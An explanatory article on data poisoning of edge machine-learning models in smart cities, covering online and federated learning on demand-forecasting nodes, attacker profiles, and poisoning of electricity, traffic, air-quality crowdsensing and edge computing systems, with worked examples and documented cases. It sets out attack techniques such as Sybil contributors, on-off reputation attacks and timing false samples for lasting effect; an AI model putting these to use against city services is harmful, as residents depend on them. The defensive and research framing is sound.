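# Data poisoning attacks on edge AI in smart cities

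## How city devices learn from sensor data, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is the falsification of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model learns something wrong. A smart city runs services such as electricity, traffic and water on readings from networked sensors, and much of the data its models learn from comes from cheap devices in streets, basements and homes. Edge AI refers to machine-learning models that run, and sometimes train, on devices or local servers near the data source rather than in a distant data centre. In *SoK*, a survey of the security and safety of edge AI, Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) list shorter delays and lighter network traffic among the reasons for working this way. They also note that edge devices have much less protection against manipulation than a central system whose operators can monitor everything.

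Suppose a small computer in a local substation serves a neighbourhood of 200 homes, which together draw about 100 kilowatts (kW) on an ordinary evening. The computer uses readings from the household electricity meters and a weather sensor to forecast the homes' demand for the next hour. It is an edge node, a local device or server that gathers readings from many sensors and hosts the model that uses them.

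### From a reading to a decision

A meter measures what one home consumes and sends the figure to a gateway, which collects the signals of many meters and passes them on to the node. The weather sensor sends the outdoor temperature by the same route. The node adds up the meter readings, discards obvious gaps and stores the result in its cache, the limited memory where it holds recent samples before overwriting them. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar general sequence, in which end devices collect data, an edge node aggregates and stores it and trains a local model on it, and a remote server takes over the heaviest computation where necessary. Throughout, the node answers requests for predictions with its current model, so what it learns at six o'clock affects the forecast for seven without a testing period in between.

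Each stored sample consists of features and a label. The features are the inputs to the forecast, here the temperature, the time of day and the demand of the past few hours. The label is the right answer, here the demand that followed. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, identifies the shortage of labels as the obstacle that most often keeps laboratory methods out of real use, since somebody normally has to supply the right answers. Demand forecasting largely avoids this problem because the node can wait an hour for the meters to report the true figure. The drawback is that the same meters supply the label and, an hour later, one of the features, and no person looks at either.

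The forecast then goes to an operator or an automatic controller, which may charge a battery, bring in extra supply or do nothing. Real designs divide the work differently. *A Survey on the Computing Continuum and Meta-Operating Systems* gives a load-forecasting example in which concentrators gather the household readings and training takes place on local edge servers or in the cloud, depending on how much delay the application tolerates. *PrivEdge*, a system for detecting electricity theft, runs preprocessing and part of the model on the smart-meter gateway, which is a Raspberry Pi 4, an inexpensive single-board computer.

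### Where the training happens

Whether anyone can poison the node after its installation depends on where its model trains.

In the simplest arrangement, engineers train the model once in a data centre, and the device only makes predictions. *Hypnos* (2026), a proposal for learning on edge devices, describes this pattern as typical. A false reading can still spoil a prediction, but it does not change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To poison the model, an attacker would have had to reach the original training data. However, *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that predict continuously but take their parameters from periodic training elsewhere. If the operator retrains such a system on readings collected in the field, false readings do reach the model, but later, and a person has some opportunity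 to inspect them first.

A model that trains on the device as well as running there can be poisoned for as long as it trains. It has usually had some training already. Wingarz and colleagues describe a hybrid in which central training produces a first model and the edge device then fine-tunes it on local data. The device does this through online learning, updating the model as each reading or small batch arrives, usually without keeping the old data. Anyone who can falsify the arriving readings can influence the model without touching its software.

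Federated learning extends this to many devices, which train on their own data and send model updates, not data, to a server that combines them. Belgoumri and colleagues describe a process that repeats in rounds. With 50 of the neighbourhood nodes described above, the server would pick some and send them the current shared model. Those nodes would train it further on local readings and return the result. The server would then average the returned models, commonly giving more weight to nodes with more data, and begin the next round with the average. Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, consider a layered version promising for smart cities, in which local gateways or regional servers combine updates from nearby devices before passing them upwards. An attacker can poison the model for as long as the rounds continue, by corrupting a participating node's readings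 or the update it sends. False readings from one neighbourhood enter the average and can affect forecasts in neighbourhoods where no meter has been tampered with.

Devices that learn after installation are well studied, but there appears to be no published count of how many city systems use them, so any estimate of how many cities are exposed to poisoning after installation would be a guess. *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025), a survey of practice, describes on-device training as "much less common" than training in the cloud and then compressing the model. It attributes this to limited computing power but gives no percentage. Pavan and colleagues reviewed about 70 on-device learning papers, and among those that aimed at a real application under continuously changing conditions, they found only sensor calibration. However, their survey focuses on microcontrollers (single-chip computers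 with at most a megabyte or so of working memory) and largely leaves out machines the size of a Raspberry Pi, which would be more plausible as neighbourhood nodes. *At the Confluence of Artificial Intelligence and Edge Computing in IoT-Based Applications* lists electricity-forecasting studies that used a Raspberry Pi, an ordinary PC or other local servers, and *Heterogeneity-aware personalised federated learning for household energy forecasting* (Das, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses data from real smart meters.

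### Why the node keeps training

Training on the device uses memory and energy and opens the model to manipulation, but it lets the model adapt to concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data or in the relation that the model has learned. Pavan and colleagues define drift using pₜ(x, y), the probability of seeing features x together with label y at time t. Drift has occurred if pₜ differs from pₜ₋₁ at some time t after installation. They note that without drift, learning on the device has no advantage over collecting more data and retraining offline.

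Electricity demand changes over time. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, and gives seasonal shifts in consumption as an example. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) documents several kinds of drift in Alberta, Canada. COVID-19 lockdowns and wildfires changed demand suddenly, whereas the adoption of renewable energy changes it slowly. In the province's South planning region, system load fell by 6.5%, mainly because generation on customers' own sites had replaced supply from the grid, while the actual loss of load was closer to 0.5%.

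A frozen model would have kept forecasting the old load. *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction* (2025), which uses a type of neural network designed for sequences, cites work showing that static load-forecasting models may deteriorate as the data stream evolves. According to *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026), researchers have tried online learning in load forecasting to limit this decay without retraining the whole model. The Alberta figures also show why online learning complicates security. A recorded fall of 6.5% with hardly any change in consumption looks like a fault or fraud, but it was neither. An attacker who forged the same fall would produce much the same data, and a model meant to follow the real change will tend to follow the forged one.

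These devices also have too little memory to keep much training data. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, the most restricted class of microcontroller has between 8 and 264 kilobytes of working memory, which during training must hold the model, the current input, intermediate results and stored samples all at once. Such devices therefore usually train on each sample once and then overwrite it. *Online data poisoning attack against edge AI paradigm for IoT-enabled smart city* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) assumes this kind of training, in which samples arrive over time, each trains the model once, and new samples periodically replace the contents of the cache.

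A neighbourhood node may not need to discard its readings. A year of hourly readings from 200 homes comes to about 1.75 million numbers, or some 7 megabytes at four bytes each. No microcontroller in that class could hold them, but a single-board computer easily could, so overwriting them there would be a design choice. With video, or thousands of measurements a second, storage becomes a real limit again. Lourenço and colleagues likewise regard single-pass training without storage as too strong a requirement in many cases. They recommend considering experience replay, in which the device keeps a few selected past samples and trains on them again. These samples are held in a rehearsal buffer, which survives when the node overwrites its cache. The buffer's usual purpose is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge as a network trains on new data. If the node keeps no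 past samples, anyone who later suspects an attack cannot examine the readings that changed the model.

### What one update does

The update itself fits on one line:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α ∇J(Dₜ, θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ₋₁ and θₜ are the model's parameters before and after the update, and Dₜ is the set of samples in the cache at step t. The loss J measures how badly the model with the old parameters fits those samples. Its gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇J, points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate α sets the length of the step. Zhu and colleagues start from a step of this form, with a loss that may also include a penalty to restrain the parameters.

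For forecasts the usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and true value:

MSE = (1/b) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

where b is the number of samples in the cache, ŷᵢ the forecast for sample i, yᵢ the demand that the meters then reported, and Σ the sum over all b samples. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. An error of 10 kW contributes 100 to the sum and an error of 50 kW contributes 2,500.

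A model with one adjustable parameter shows how the rule works. Suppose the node forecasts 60 kW plus θ kilowatts for every degree below 15 °C, and θ is 8. At 10 °C it forecasts 100 kW, but the meters then report 110 kW, so the error (forecast minus reading) is −10 kW. The gradient of the squared error is twice the error times the number of degrees, 2 × (−10) × 5 = −100. With a learning rate of 0.002, the update raises θ from 8 to 8.2. The node would now forecast 101 kW in the same weather, a tenth of the way from its old forecast to the reported figure, and it will keep moving towards that figure if readings on later evenings match it.

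The rule does not check whether the reported demand is true. If someone had made the meters report 150 kW, the same arithmetic would have raised θ to 9. The usual way of checking an online model might not detect the problem either. In the standard procedure for drifting data, which Pavan and colleagues describe, each sample is used first to test the current model and then to update it. On a live node, the test compares the forecast with the reported demand, so once the model has adapted to false reports, its measured error can be small while its forecasts are wrong for the actual neighbourhood.

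### Poisoning and the attacks it resembles

Falsified data can harm a node without poisoning it, and the related terms are easy to confuse. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as separate classes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Four kinds of tampering matter for the demand node.

| Attack | What the attacker falsifies | What happens to the demand node |
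|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Readings that enter training | The parameters shift, and later forecasts go wrong even when the readings are true |
| Model poisoning | The update that a participant in federated learning sends | The shared model shifts, possibly without a single false reading |
| Evasion | An input designed to fool a finished model | One forecast goes wrong, and the parameters stay as they were |
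| False data injection | A measurement on which a decision depends | One decision goes wrong, and nothing trains on the measurement |

Evasion and false data injection both leave the model unchanged, but evasion exploits a weakness in what the model has learned. Wingarz and colleagues describe finding "pockets" in which a model behaves in an unintended way, so that a slightly altered temperature might produce an absurd forecast. False data injection doesn't require such a weakness, or even a model. If the operator's screen shows 150 kW when the true demand is 110 kW, the operator may respond sensibly to the false reading by bringing in supply that nobody needs. Usage varies, however. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word "evasion" for manipulated inputs that require no knowledge of the training data, and calls the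 rest adversarial attacks.

False data injection and data poisoning differ in what the system does with the reading, and one forged number can be both. On a node that only predicts, a false temperature at six o'clock ruins the forecast for seven and has dropped out of the inputs by midnight. On a node that also trains, it ruins the same forecast and changes the model's parameters θ. The change need not be permanent, because later updates on true readings pull the parameters back. Wingarz and colleagues report that models in federated learning can recover this way once data poisoning stops, and that attackers therefore have to stay active at least through the later stages of training. A node in a substation keeps training indefinitely, so its attacker can choose when to strike but must keep supplying false data for the damage to last.

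Model poisoning requires the attacker to have more control. Wingarz and colleagues describe an attacker who completely controls a participating device, including its local training, and can enlarge the false part of an update so that it survives averaging. Someone who has only tampered with a weather sensor cannot control the training or enlarge the update this way.

### Describing an attacker

Researchers test a poisoning defence against a specific attacker profile, defined by what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The result holds only for that profile.

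An untargeted attack is meant to cause general damage, such as making a demand forecast less accurate at all hours. A targeted attack is meant to cause one chosen error and leave everything else intact. For example, the forecast might be too low on very cold evenings, when a shortfall does the most harm, but stay accurate on the other days of the year. Wingarz and colleagues consider targeted attacks stealthier because overall performance stays more or less stable. An extreme form is the backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until an input contains a signal that the attacker planted during training.

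Attackers also differ in what they know. Ramirez and colleagues list five things an attacker may try to learn: the features, the type of model, the learning algorithm, its settings and the training data. A white-box attacker knows all five and any defence as well. A black-box attacker knows none of them but may still be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, but the term's meaning varies. Ramirez and colleagues use it for an attacker who may know even the trained parameters but doesn't know the defence. In work on edge forecasting, it usually means an attacker who knows the type of model and some of the data but not the trained parameters. This second attacker is considerably weaker, and results for one do not carry over to the other. The weaker version fits the neighbourhood node better, because somebody listening at the gateway can see readings go by but cannot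 know all the training data when future readings do not exist yet.

An attacker may alter the features, the labels or both. Most of the vocabulary comes from research on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories (Ramirez and colleagues explicitly limit their survey to them). Changing a classifier's label means swapping one category for another, but a forecast's label is a quantity, which the attacker can shift by any amount, including one small enough that the reading still looks normal for that evening. In the running example, the weather sensor affects only features. The meters affect labels first and features an hour later, so falsifying them alters both without extra effort.

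The last item is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Ramirez and colleagues put the usual limit in the literature below 30%. For a node that adds up its meters, this rate is different from the share of devices that are hacked. An attacker who can replace the neighbourhood total in one hour out of twenty controls 5% of the samples and can make each of them badly wrong. An attacker who doubles the readings of ten of the 200 meters affects every sample, but raises each total by only about 5 kW in a total of 100 kW. An attacker who controls a single weather sensor used in every sample has a poisoning rate of 100% by count, but controls only one feature among several.

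## How false readings reach the training data of city services

Who can poison a city model depends largely on who supplies its readings. An electricity company owns its meters and knows where each one is installed. But a traffic model may learn from strangers' phones, and an air-quality model from sensors that residents have mounted on their own balconies.

False data injection becomes poisoning only when a model trains on the false readings. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks on connected industrial equipment, makes the same distinction. Research on city services often doesn't make it clearly, so it is worth checking in each case below whether a model trains on the false readings.

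### Electricity

Household meters supply most of the training data for an electricity demand forecast, and a weather sensor or weather service supplies the rest. The readings travel over fibre, microwave links, power lines or radio. *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection* (Tayseer, Talaat and colleagues, 2025) identifies weaknesses in these links as what makes tampering possible.

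An attacker gains more by tampering further along the route. Rigging a single meter hardly changes the neighbourhood's total, but an attacker who compromises the gateway can rewrite the readings of every meter behind it. Raising the readings of 200 homes by 0.1 kW each would add a false 20 kW, and a check on individual meters would probably miss it.

An attacker can alter the weather data without touching the company's equipment. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) considers an attacker who alters publicly sourced inputs, such as weather data, before a forecasting server processes them. This is evasion, but the same altered feed would poison a node that also trained on it.

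Several experiments have measured the effect of falsified records on forecasts. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes one in which researchers multiplied past load values by random errors. When they changed 30% of the values by more than 40%, the mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the forecast error as a share of the true load) rose from 5.22% to 10%. The attack was crude, since changes of that size are fairly easy to spot. It would also require extensive access, because the attacker must rewrite nearly a third of a company's records.

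*Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data of Smart* (2021) reports a much larger effect inside a single smart home. The researchers used data from appliances, a wireless sensor network and a weather station to poison linear regression models, which forecast consumption as a weighted sum of the inputs. With a poisoning rate of 10%, they could change a predicted value by up to 287%. This figure is a worst case, not an average, so it is not comparable with the doubling above. One home's appliances also use little power, so a large percentage change may amount to only a few watts.

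An attacker can compromise load forecasts by altering only the temperature data used to train them. *Data Poisoning* (2024), an overview of the threat to power grids, cites experiments by Liang and colleagues, who altered the training data for load, for temperature and for both. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with detectors in place.

Tayseer and colleagues used data closer to those of a real city service, five months of readings from 2,089 smart meters under Egypt's Suez Canal Authority. They simulated attacks on half of the data set by scaling readings, ramping them and changing them at random. Their detector reached an overall accuracy of 99.3%, but false readings would normally be much rarer in a working network. The figure also does not measure how much false readings would damage a forecast if they reached training.

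A less accurate forecast does not disrupt the service if the operator's reserve covers the error. Suppose the node forecasts 100 kW and the operator keeps another 15 kW in reserve. If the homes draw 110 kW, the reserve is enough. If they draw 120 kW, the neighbourhood is 5 kW short, and the operator must find more power quickly or disconnect some of the load. To cause a failure, an attacker has to push the error past the reserve at an hour when supply is tight. Most experiments report the average error over a year, from which it is hard to tell whether that would happen.

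*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a study of evasion, found that attacks which lowered the forecast were usually more successful than attacks which raised it, and judged them more harmful. A forecast that is too low leaves operators unable to meet the real load, while one that is too high makes them start generators they don't need. *Efficient Data Aggregation in Smart Grids* gives the example of false high meter readings that lead a forecasting system to predict a shortage and trigger a needless emergency dispatch. Operators may also use load forecasts to plan how to restore supply after an outage, so a wrong forecast can hamper the recovery.

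In some proposed systems, the model would make the decision itself. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality of Neural Power* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) studies models that replace the calculation of how much each generator should produce. It compares how well three designs withstand poisoning, judging the resulting schedules by cost and feasibility (whether the grid could physically carry them out). Poisoning such a model could produce an impossible schedule directly, without first causing a wrong demand forecast.

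### Road traffic

Drivers' phones and vehicles supply much of the data for traffic models. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google Maps users who agree to share their movements, and points out that any malicious or hacked user can send false data. The attacker doesn't need access to the server or to anyone else's phone.

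A single phone counts as only one driver among many, so an attacker has a reason to run more. In a Sybil attack, one person operates many false, seemingly independent contributors. Similarly, one connected car can pose as several in the radio broadcasts that such cars use to announce their presence. *Sybil Attacks Detection and Traceability Mechanism Based on Beacon Packets in Connected* proposes using differences in the broadcasts to trace the vehicle responsible, and reports an average accuracy of 98.53% in experiments.

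If the real drivers on a street travel at 40 km/h, and an attacker adds an equal number of fake drivers at 10 km/h at eight every morning, the average reported speed falls to 25 km/h. A model trained on these readings will learn to predict congestion there at eight, and a navigation service that relies on it will send drivers elsewhere. The error then becomes harder to correct, because fewer real cars use the street and there are fewer accurate readings to offset the false ones. The diverted cars may also cause real congestion on other streets.

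Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, address misdirected traffic by choosing where to add sensors. They group possible attacks by the best routing response to each, then place sensors on the roads where readings would distinguish the groups. Fewer sensors are needed because the method doesn't have to distinguish attacks that call for the same response. They illustrate it on a standard model of the road network of Anaheim, California, with more than 400 nodes and 900 links.

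Wang and colleagues study a more precise attack, in which the attacker chooses the model that the victim should end up with. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

minimise |S(x) − y*| subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ

Here x̄ is the genuine training data, x is the altered data, S(x) is the model that training on x produces, and y* is the model the attacker wants. The limit δ keeps the alterations small enough to escape notice. The problem is bi-level because each attempt to improve x requires knowing the result of training, which is itself an optimisation.

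Poisoning attacks commonly follow the gradient of S(x), the trained model as a function of the data x. But traffic models often include fixed constraints, such as a shortest and longest green phase for a signal, and these can put kinks in S(x) where no gradient exists. Wang and colleagues give a small example in which the trained solution is |x| and the attacker wants to maximise x + 2|x|. There is no single slope at x = 0, but moving x up by one unit gains 3 and moving it down by one gains only 1, so the attacker moves it up. Their method calculates such one-sided slopes at each step, and they prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to any target model that altered data can produce.

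They demonstrated the attack in a simulation on a model that detects lane changes from vehicle trajectories. A targeted error could make the system overlook the manoeuvres the attacker has chosen. However, the attacker in this work has full knowledge of the training data and the model. Someone with a few hacked phones would know much less, so the experiment is better evidence of the weakness of constrained models than of the likelihood of such an attack on a road.

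Privacy protection can make false trajectories easier to hide. Under local differential privacy, each phone adds random noise to its data before sharing it, so the server never receives the true route. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) presents TRAP, an attack on such schemes. Testing every combination of false routes would take too long, so TRAP uses a shortcut to search for effective ones. The attacker can also accept a weaker effect to make the attack harder to detect. Simple defences did not stop the attack.

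### Air-quality monitoring

Official stations measure air pollution accurately, but they are expensive and far apart. Crowdsensing, in which members of the public contribute readings from their own devices or vehicles, can fill the gaps. *Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* (Marche, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) reviews projects that put cheap sensors on buses, private cars and shared bicycles. Some of these projects train models to forecast pollution. Only three of the projects cited in the paper discuss security.

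An attacker might take control of a sensor through its firmware, the software built into the device. Marche and colleagues describe devices that install updates without checking them and store passwords in firmware, where anyone who extracts it can read them. If every device in a project shares one password, an attacker could buy a single device and extract the password for all of them. Marche and colleagues also note that MQTT, a widely used protocol for messages between devices, does not encrypt messages by default, so someone on the network path can intercept and alter a reading. An attacker without a sensor can also send a forged message in the correct format.

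An attacker can tamper with a sensor's surroundings without access to its software. According to Marche and colleagues, cheap sensors respond to temperature, humidity and gases other than the one they should measure. They describe this as a source of ordinary error, but someone could exploit it by changing the air near the sensor, much as sound can distort an accelerometer's readings. Encryption and device authentication offer no protection, because the data still comes from a genuine device measuring the manipulated air.

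Marche and colleagues mention a system that predicts pollution to warn people with respiratory problems. If its model were trained on falsely low readings, it could forecast clean air on a polluted day, and those people would get no warning.

Sybil contributors are a particular danger in crowdsensing because joining is easy. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) assumes that the attacker adds malicious workers (the field's term for contributors), on the grounds that this is more realistic than altering the data of honest ones. The attacker chooses false values that maximize the error in selected results. The study also assumes that the attacker knows all the honest data, which is plausible where stations publish their readings.

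The number of false contributors an attacker needs depends on how the platform combines reports. Suppose 20 honest sensors in a district report 40 micrograms of fine dust per cubic metre, and one person registers ten false sensors that report 10. The average drops from 40 to 30, but the median, or middle value, stays at 40 as long as honest sensors are in the majority. In practice, honest readings vary, so the attacker could still shift the median within the range of those readings.

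Platforms can also give more weight to contributors who have been reliable in the past, but attackers can adapt to this too. *RCoD*, a proposal for judging contributors by reputation, describes the on–off attack, in which a participant reports honestly for a long time to earn a good score and then sends false values. *FIRST* (2018) considers a collusion attack, in which several participants send the same false report, and may fake GPS positions close to one another, so that their reports look like independent confirmation.

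Payment gives people a reason to cheat even if they have no interest in harming the city. *RDPP-TD* (2025) covers workers who submit similar data together to claim rewards fraudulently. *Poisoning behavioral-based worker selection in mobile crowdsensing using generative adversarial networks* (2025) attacks the models that select workers for tasks. It creates poisoned training points with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates samples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. In simulations on a real-life data set, the attack compromised the models of the targeted workers and evaded an outlier detector. The study also assessed how much pay the victims lost. This is poisoning in the strict sense, but its effect on a pollution map would be indirect, since excluding honest workers gives more influence to those who remain.

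Attackers can also learn how far they can falsify readings without being caught. Ramirez and colleagues describe DeepPois, an attack in which malicious workers see only their own sensor readings and the results that the platform publishes. The workers improve through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), and DeepPois accumulated more reward than two comparison attacks. The reward measures success by the attacker's own criteria, not how far the published results were from the truth.

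In crowdsensing, too, attackers can hide false data in the noise added to protect privacy. *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that assumes these attackers observe it and adjust their strategy, which is a harder test than a fixed attack.

### Wireless edge computing

At the wireless edge, the training data can be requests for computing power. A phone, car or camera sends a request to run a task on a nearby server, and the request includes the task's requirements. A model can learn from past requests which kind of server suits which task, so anyone who can send requests can also influence what it learns.

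Salmi and Bogucka (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Communication and Computing Task Classification and Detection Techniques*, simulated such a system. Each request is defined by the delay it can tolerate, the share of data packets it can lose and the amount of computation it needs. Rating a server connection as high or low on each of these three features gives eight types. The researchers generated 1,000 requests modelled on eight mobile services, from vehicle collision avoidance (with a delay limit of 5 milliseconds) to live streaming (300 milliseconds).

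The system sorts requests into groups with k-means, which starts from random centres, assigns each request to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Doing this for every new request would take too long, so the system puts each new request in the group to which most of its nearest neighbours belong. Without an attack, the system sent only 14 requests to a server that could not meet their needs, compared with 693 when the researchers assigned requests to the servers in turn.

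One of their two attacks places false requests in the zones between groups, which widens the groups and blurs their borders. The attacker has to find the borders, and the researchers assumed that 70% of the false requests hit these zones. In the other attack, a device poses as a legitimate terminal and sends a cluster of similar requests, so that k-means forms a group that should not exist. In both attacks, the number of false requests equalled the average group size, which works out to about 125, or a ninth of the combined data.

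The number of requests sent to unsuitable servers rose from 14 to 479 with the border attack and to 551 with the false cluster. Even if the 479 included every false request, more than 350 of them were genuine. Processing time rose by 278 seconds with the border attack and by 241 seconds with the false cluster. The poisoned system still sent fewer requests to unsuitable servers than a system that handed them out in turn, but it was no longer faster. The harm would depend on the task, since an unsuitable server might make a video stutter but could also delay a collision warning until it was too late.

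To detect the attacks, Salmi and Bogucka used a Gaussian mixture model, which represents normal requests as a mix of several bell-shaped distributions and flags requests that are improbable under all of them. Against the border attack, this brought the number of unsuitable assignments close to its original level. However, the system discarded 31 legitimate requests and had to use more powerful servers, which consume more energy. The researchers chose the detection threshold that gave the highest precision (the share of flagged requests that are false). An operator under attack could not calculate precision because they would not know which requests are false.

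The masquerading device was harder to detect because its requests looked legitimate individually. The researchers therefore compared the number of groups with the number they expected from past data and checked for overlapping groups. This largely restored the grouping, although there were still 24 more unsuitable assignments and 10 more seconds of processing than without an attack. The method discarded 33 genuine requests and missed 78 false ones, which is more than half if it faced the same 125 or so false requests as before.

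Salmi and Bogucka call both attacks specific to radio communication, but their simulation omitted radio conditions such as fading. They tested the effect of false request contents, regardless of how those contents reach the network. The reference data for detection came from the same kind of artificial model as the test data, which probably made normal requests easier to recognise than they would be in a live network.

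False reports can disrupt an edge service even if no model trains on them. Yousefi, Bhattacharjee and Debroy, in *Intent-driven Data Falsification Attack on Collaborative IoT-Edge Environments*, tested drones that share video processing with a server. The server's fixed formula gives more help to drones that have used more battery. When compromised drones exaggerated their energy use, they saved up to 50% more energy, and attacks meant to make other drones miss deadlines succeeded in up to 61% of cases. This is data falsification rather than poisoning, because no model trained on the false reports. The formula would work as before once honest reports returned, but that would not restore the battery charge already lost.

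### False labels and public feedback

The demand node gets its labels from meters, but many models depend on labels that people or other devices supply. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) tests the effect of false labels. Networked vehicles jointly trained a classifier to detect anomalies, and the researchers flipped training labels on the vehicles whose own models had been most accurate. Flipping every label on the 70 best vehicles reduced average accuracy to 0.5314, close to random guessing. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker may not know in advance which vehicles to choose.

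Wang and colleagues note that label tampering tends to be easier to detect than altered features, so recent attack studies favour altering features. Label tampering may not be easier to detect in public feedback, where a city often has no independent record of the right answer. In *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*, Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues (2020) consider systems such as the chatbot Citibot vulnerable because these systems take in data from citizens. Residents of North Charleston, South Carolina, use Citibot to ask for information and request repairs. If a model learned from these requests which streets need attention, a campaign of false complaints could draw repair crews away from real damage, though the paper mentions no such attack on Citibot.

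### Documented cases

People have falsified real urban data, but the best-known cases are not confirmed poisoning. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an tampered with sensors' surroundings, as described above, by stuffing cotton gauze into air-monitoring equipment to improve official pollution figures. A court later convicted them. There is no public indication that any model was trained on the readings.

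In early 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam on nearly empty streets. This was a Sybil attack with real devices. The false readings changed the live map, but it is not publicly known whether Google later trained a model on them.

Neither the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power network nor the 2020 cyberattack on Mumbai's power supply is an established example of data poisoning, although Tayseer and colleagues cite both as examples of tampering with meter data. In Ukraine, the intruders cut off customers by opening circuit breakers through the operators' own control systems, which required neither false meter readings nor a learning model.

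The closest case to poisoning through user feedback comes from outside city services. Ahmad and colleagues list Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which the company shut down within hours after users manipulated it into posting offensive messages. Some of the messages only repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no training, although commentators often describe the chatbot as a model that learned from malicious users.

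The cases and studies above include no confirmed poisoning of a deployed city model. Such an attack could leave little evidence, because a node may overwrite the readings it trained on.

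## How a few false samples move a model that never stops learning

An attacker who poisons a fixed data set can study all of it and falsify the most useful records before training begins. A city node that learns online is harder to plan against because its training data arrives as a stream, and the attacker cannot study readings that do not exist yet. In single-pass training, each sample acts on the model only once, and every later sample acts on the result. The damage from a false reading therefore depends on when it arrives, and later true readings can repair it. But an attacker who can see how the model responds to one false reading can adjust the next, which is impossible with a data set falsified in advance.

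### A model with one feature

Suppose a model's input is always 1, so that its prediction is simply its slope θ, and the true label is always 0.5. The learning rate is 0.1, and each sample changes the slope by the learning rate times the error, taken here as the label minus the prediction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.1 (yₜ − θₜ)

This is the update rule from the demand forecast, with the factor of 2 from the squared error folded into the learning rate. The model has already learned the correct slope of 0.5. One false sample with the label 1 produces a prediction error of 0.5 and moves the slope to 0.55. Each true sample then removes a tenth of the remaining error in the slope. The first brings the slope back to 0.545, and after 22 the error has fallen to about a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.098).

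If the attacker keeps falsifying labels, damage and repair eventually balance. With 5% of the labels falsified at random, the average label is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525, so the slope settles at an average of 0.525, which is 5% too high. With 20% falsified, it settles at an average of 0.6, or 20% too high. The learning rate does not affect these averages, because a lower rate weakens each false sample but slows the repair by the same proportion. It does affect how much the slope fluctuates. At a poisoning rate of 5% and a learning rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of the slope is 0.025, as large as the average error, so at any given moment the slope may be almost right or about 10% too high.

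A sample that arrived k steps before the latest one has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ in the current slope. The latest sample counts for 10% and one that arrived 22 steps earlier for about 1%. The same five false samples in a stream of 100 can therefore have very different effects:

| Position of the five false samples | Error in the slope after sample 100 | Average error over all 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
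| The first five | 0.00001 | 0.025 |
| Every twentieth | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| The last five | 0.205 | 0.007 |

Early false samples worsen many predictions but have almost no effect on the final slope. Late ones leave a large error in the final slope, although they affect few of the 100 predictions. Which is worse depends on whether the city uses the model throughout the stream or only at the end.

### When true readings repair the damage

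In the one-feature model, every true sample helps because the input never changes. The substation's demand forecast can recover more slowly. It predicts 60 kW plus θ for each degree below 15 °C, and each sample corrects θ more in colder weather. At 10 °C, with the earlier learning rate of 0.002, each true sample removes 10% of the remaining error, so 22 hourly samples reduce the error to a tenth of its original size. At 14 °C, each sample removes only 0.4%, and the same reduction takes about 575 samples, or 24 days.

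At 15 °C or above, true readings do not correct θ. If someone falsified the readings during the last cold spell of spring, the error could remain until autumn. Nobody would notice it from the summer forecasts, because they do not depend on θ.

Experiments on image classifiers show a more severe failure to recover. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on a sequence of tasks, each with its own classes of image, without keeping old samples. Their attacker could falsify the data for one task, but had no access to the model and knew nothing about the other tasks. Even ordinary image corruptions such as blurring reduced accuracy on both earlier and later tasks. When the researchers trained on all the classes together, corrupting the same part of the data did not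 affect the other classes.

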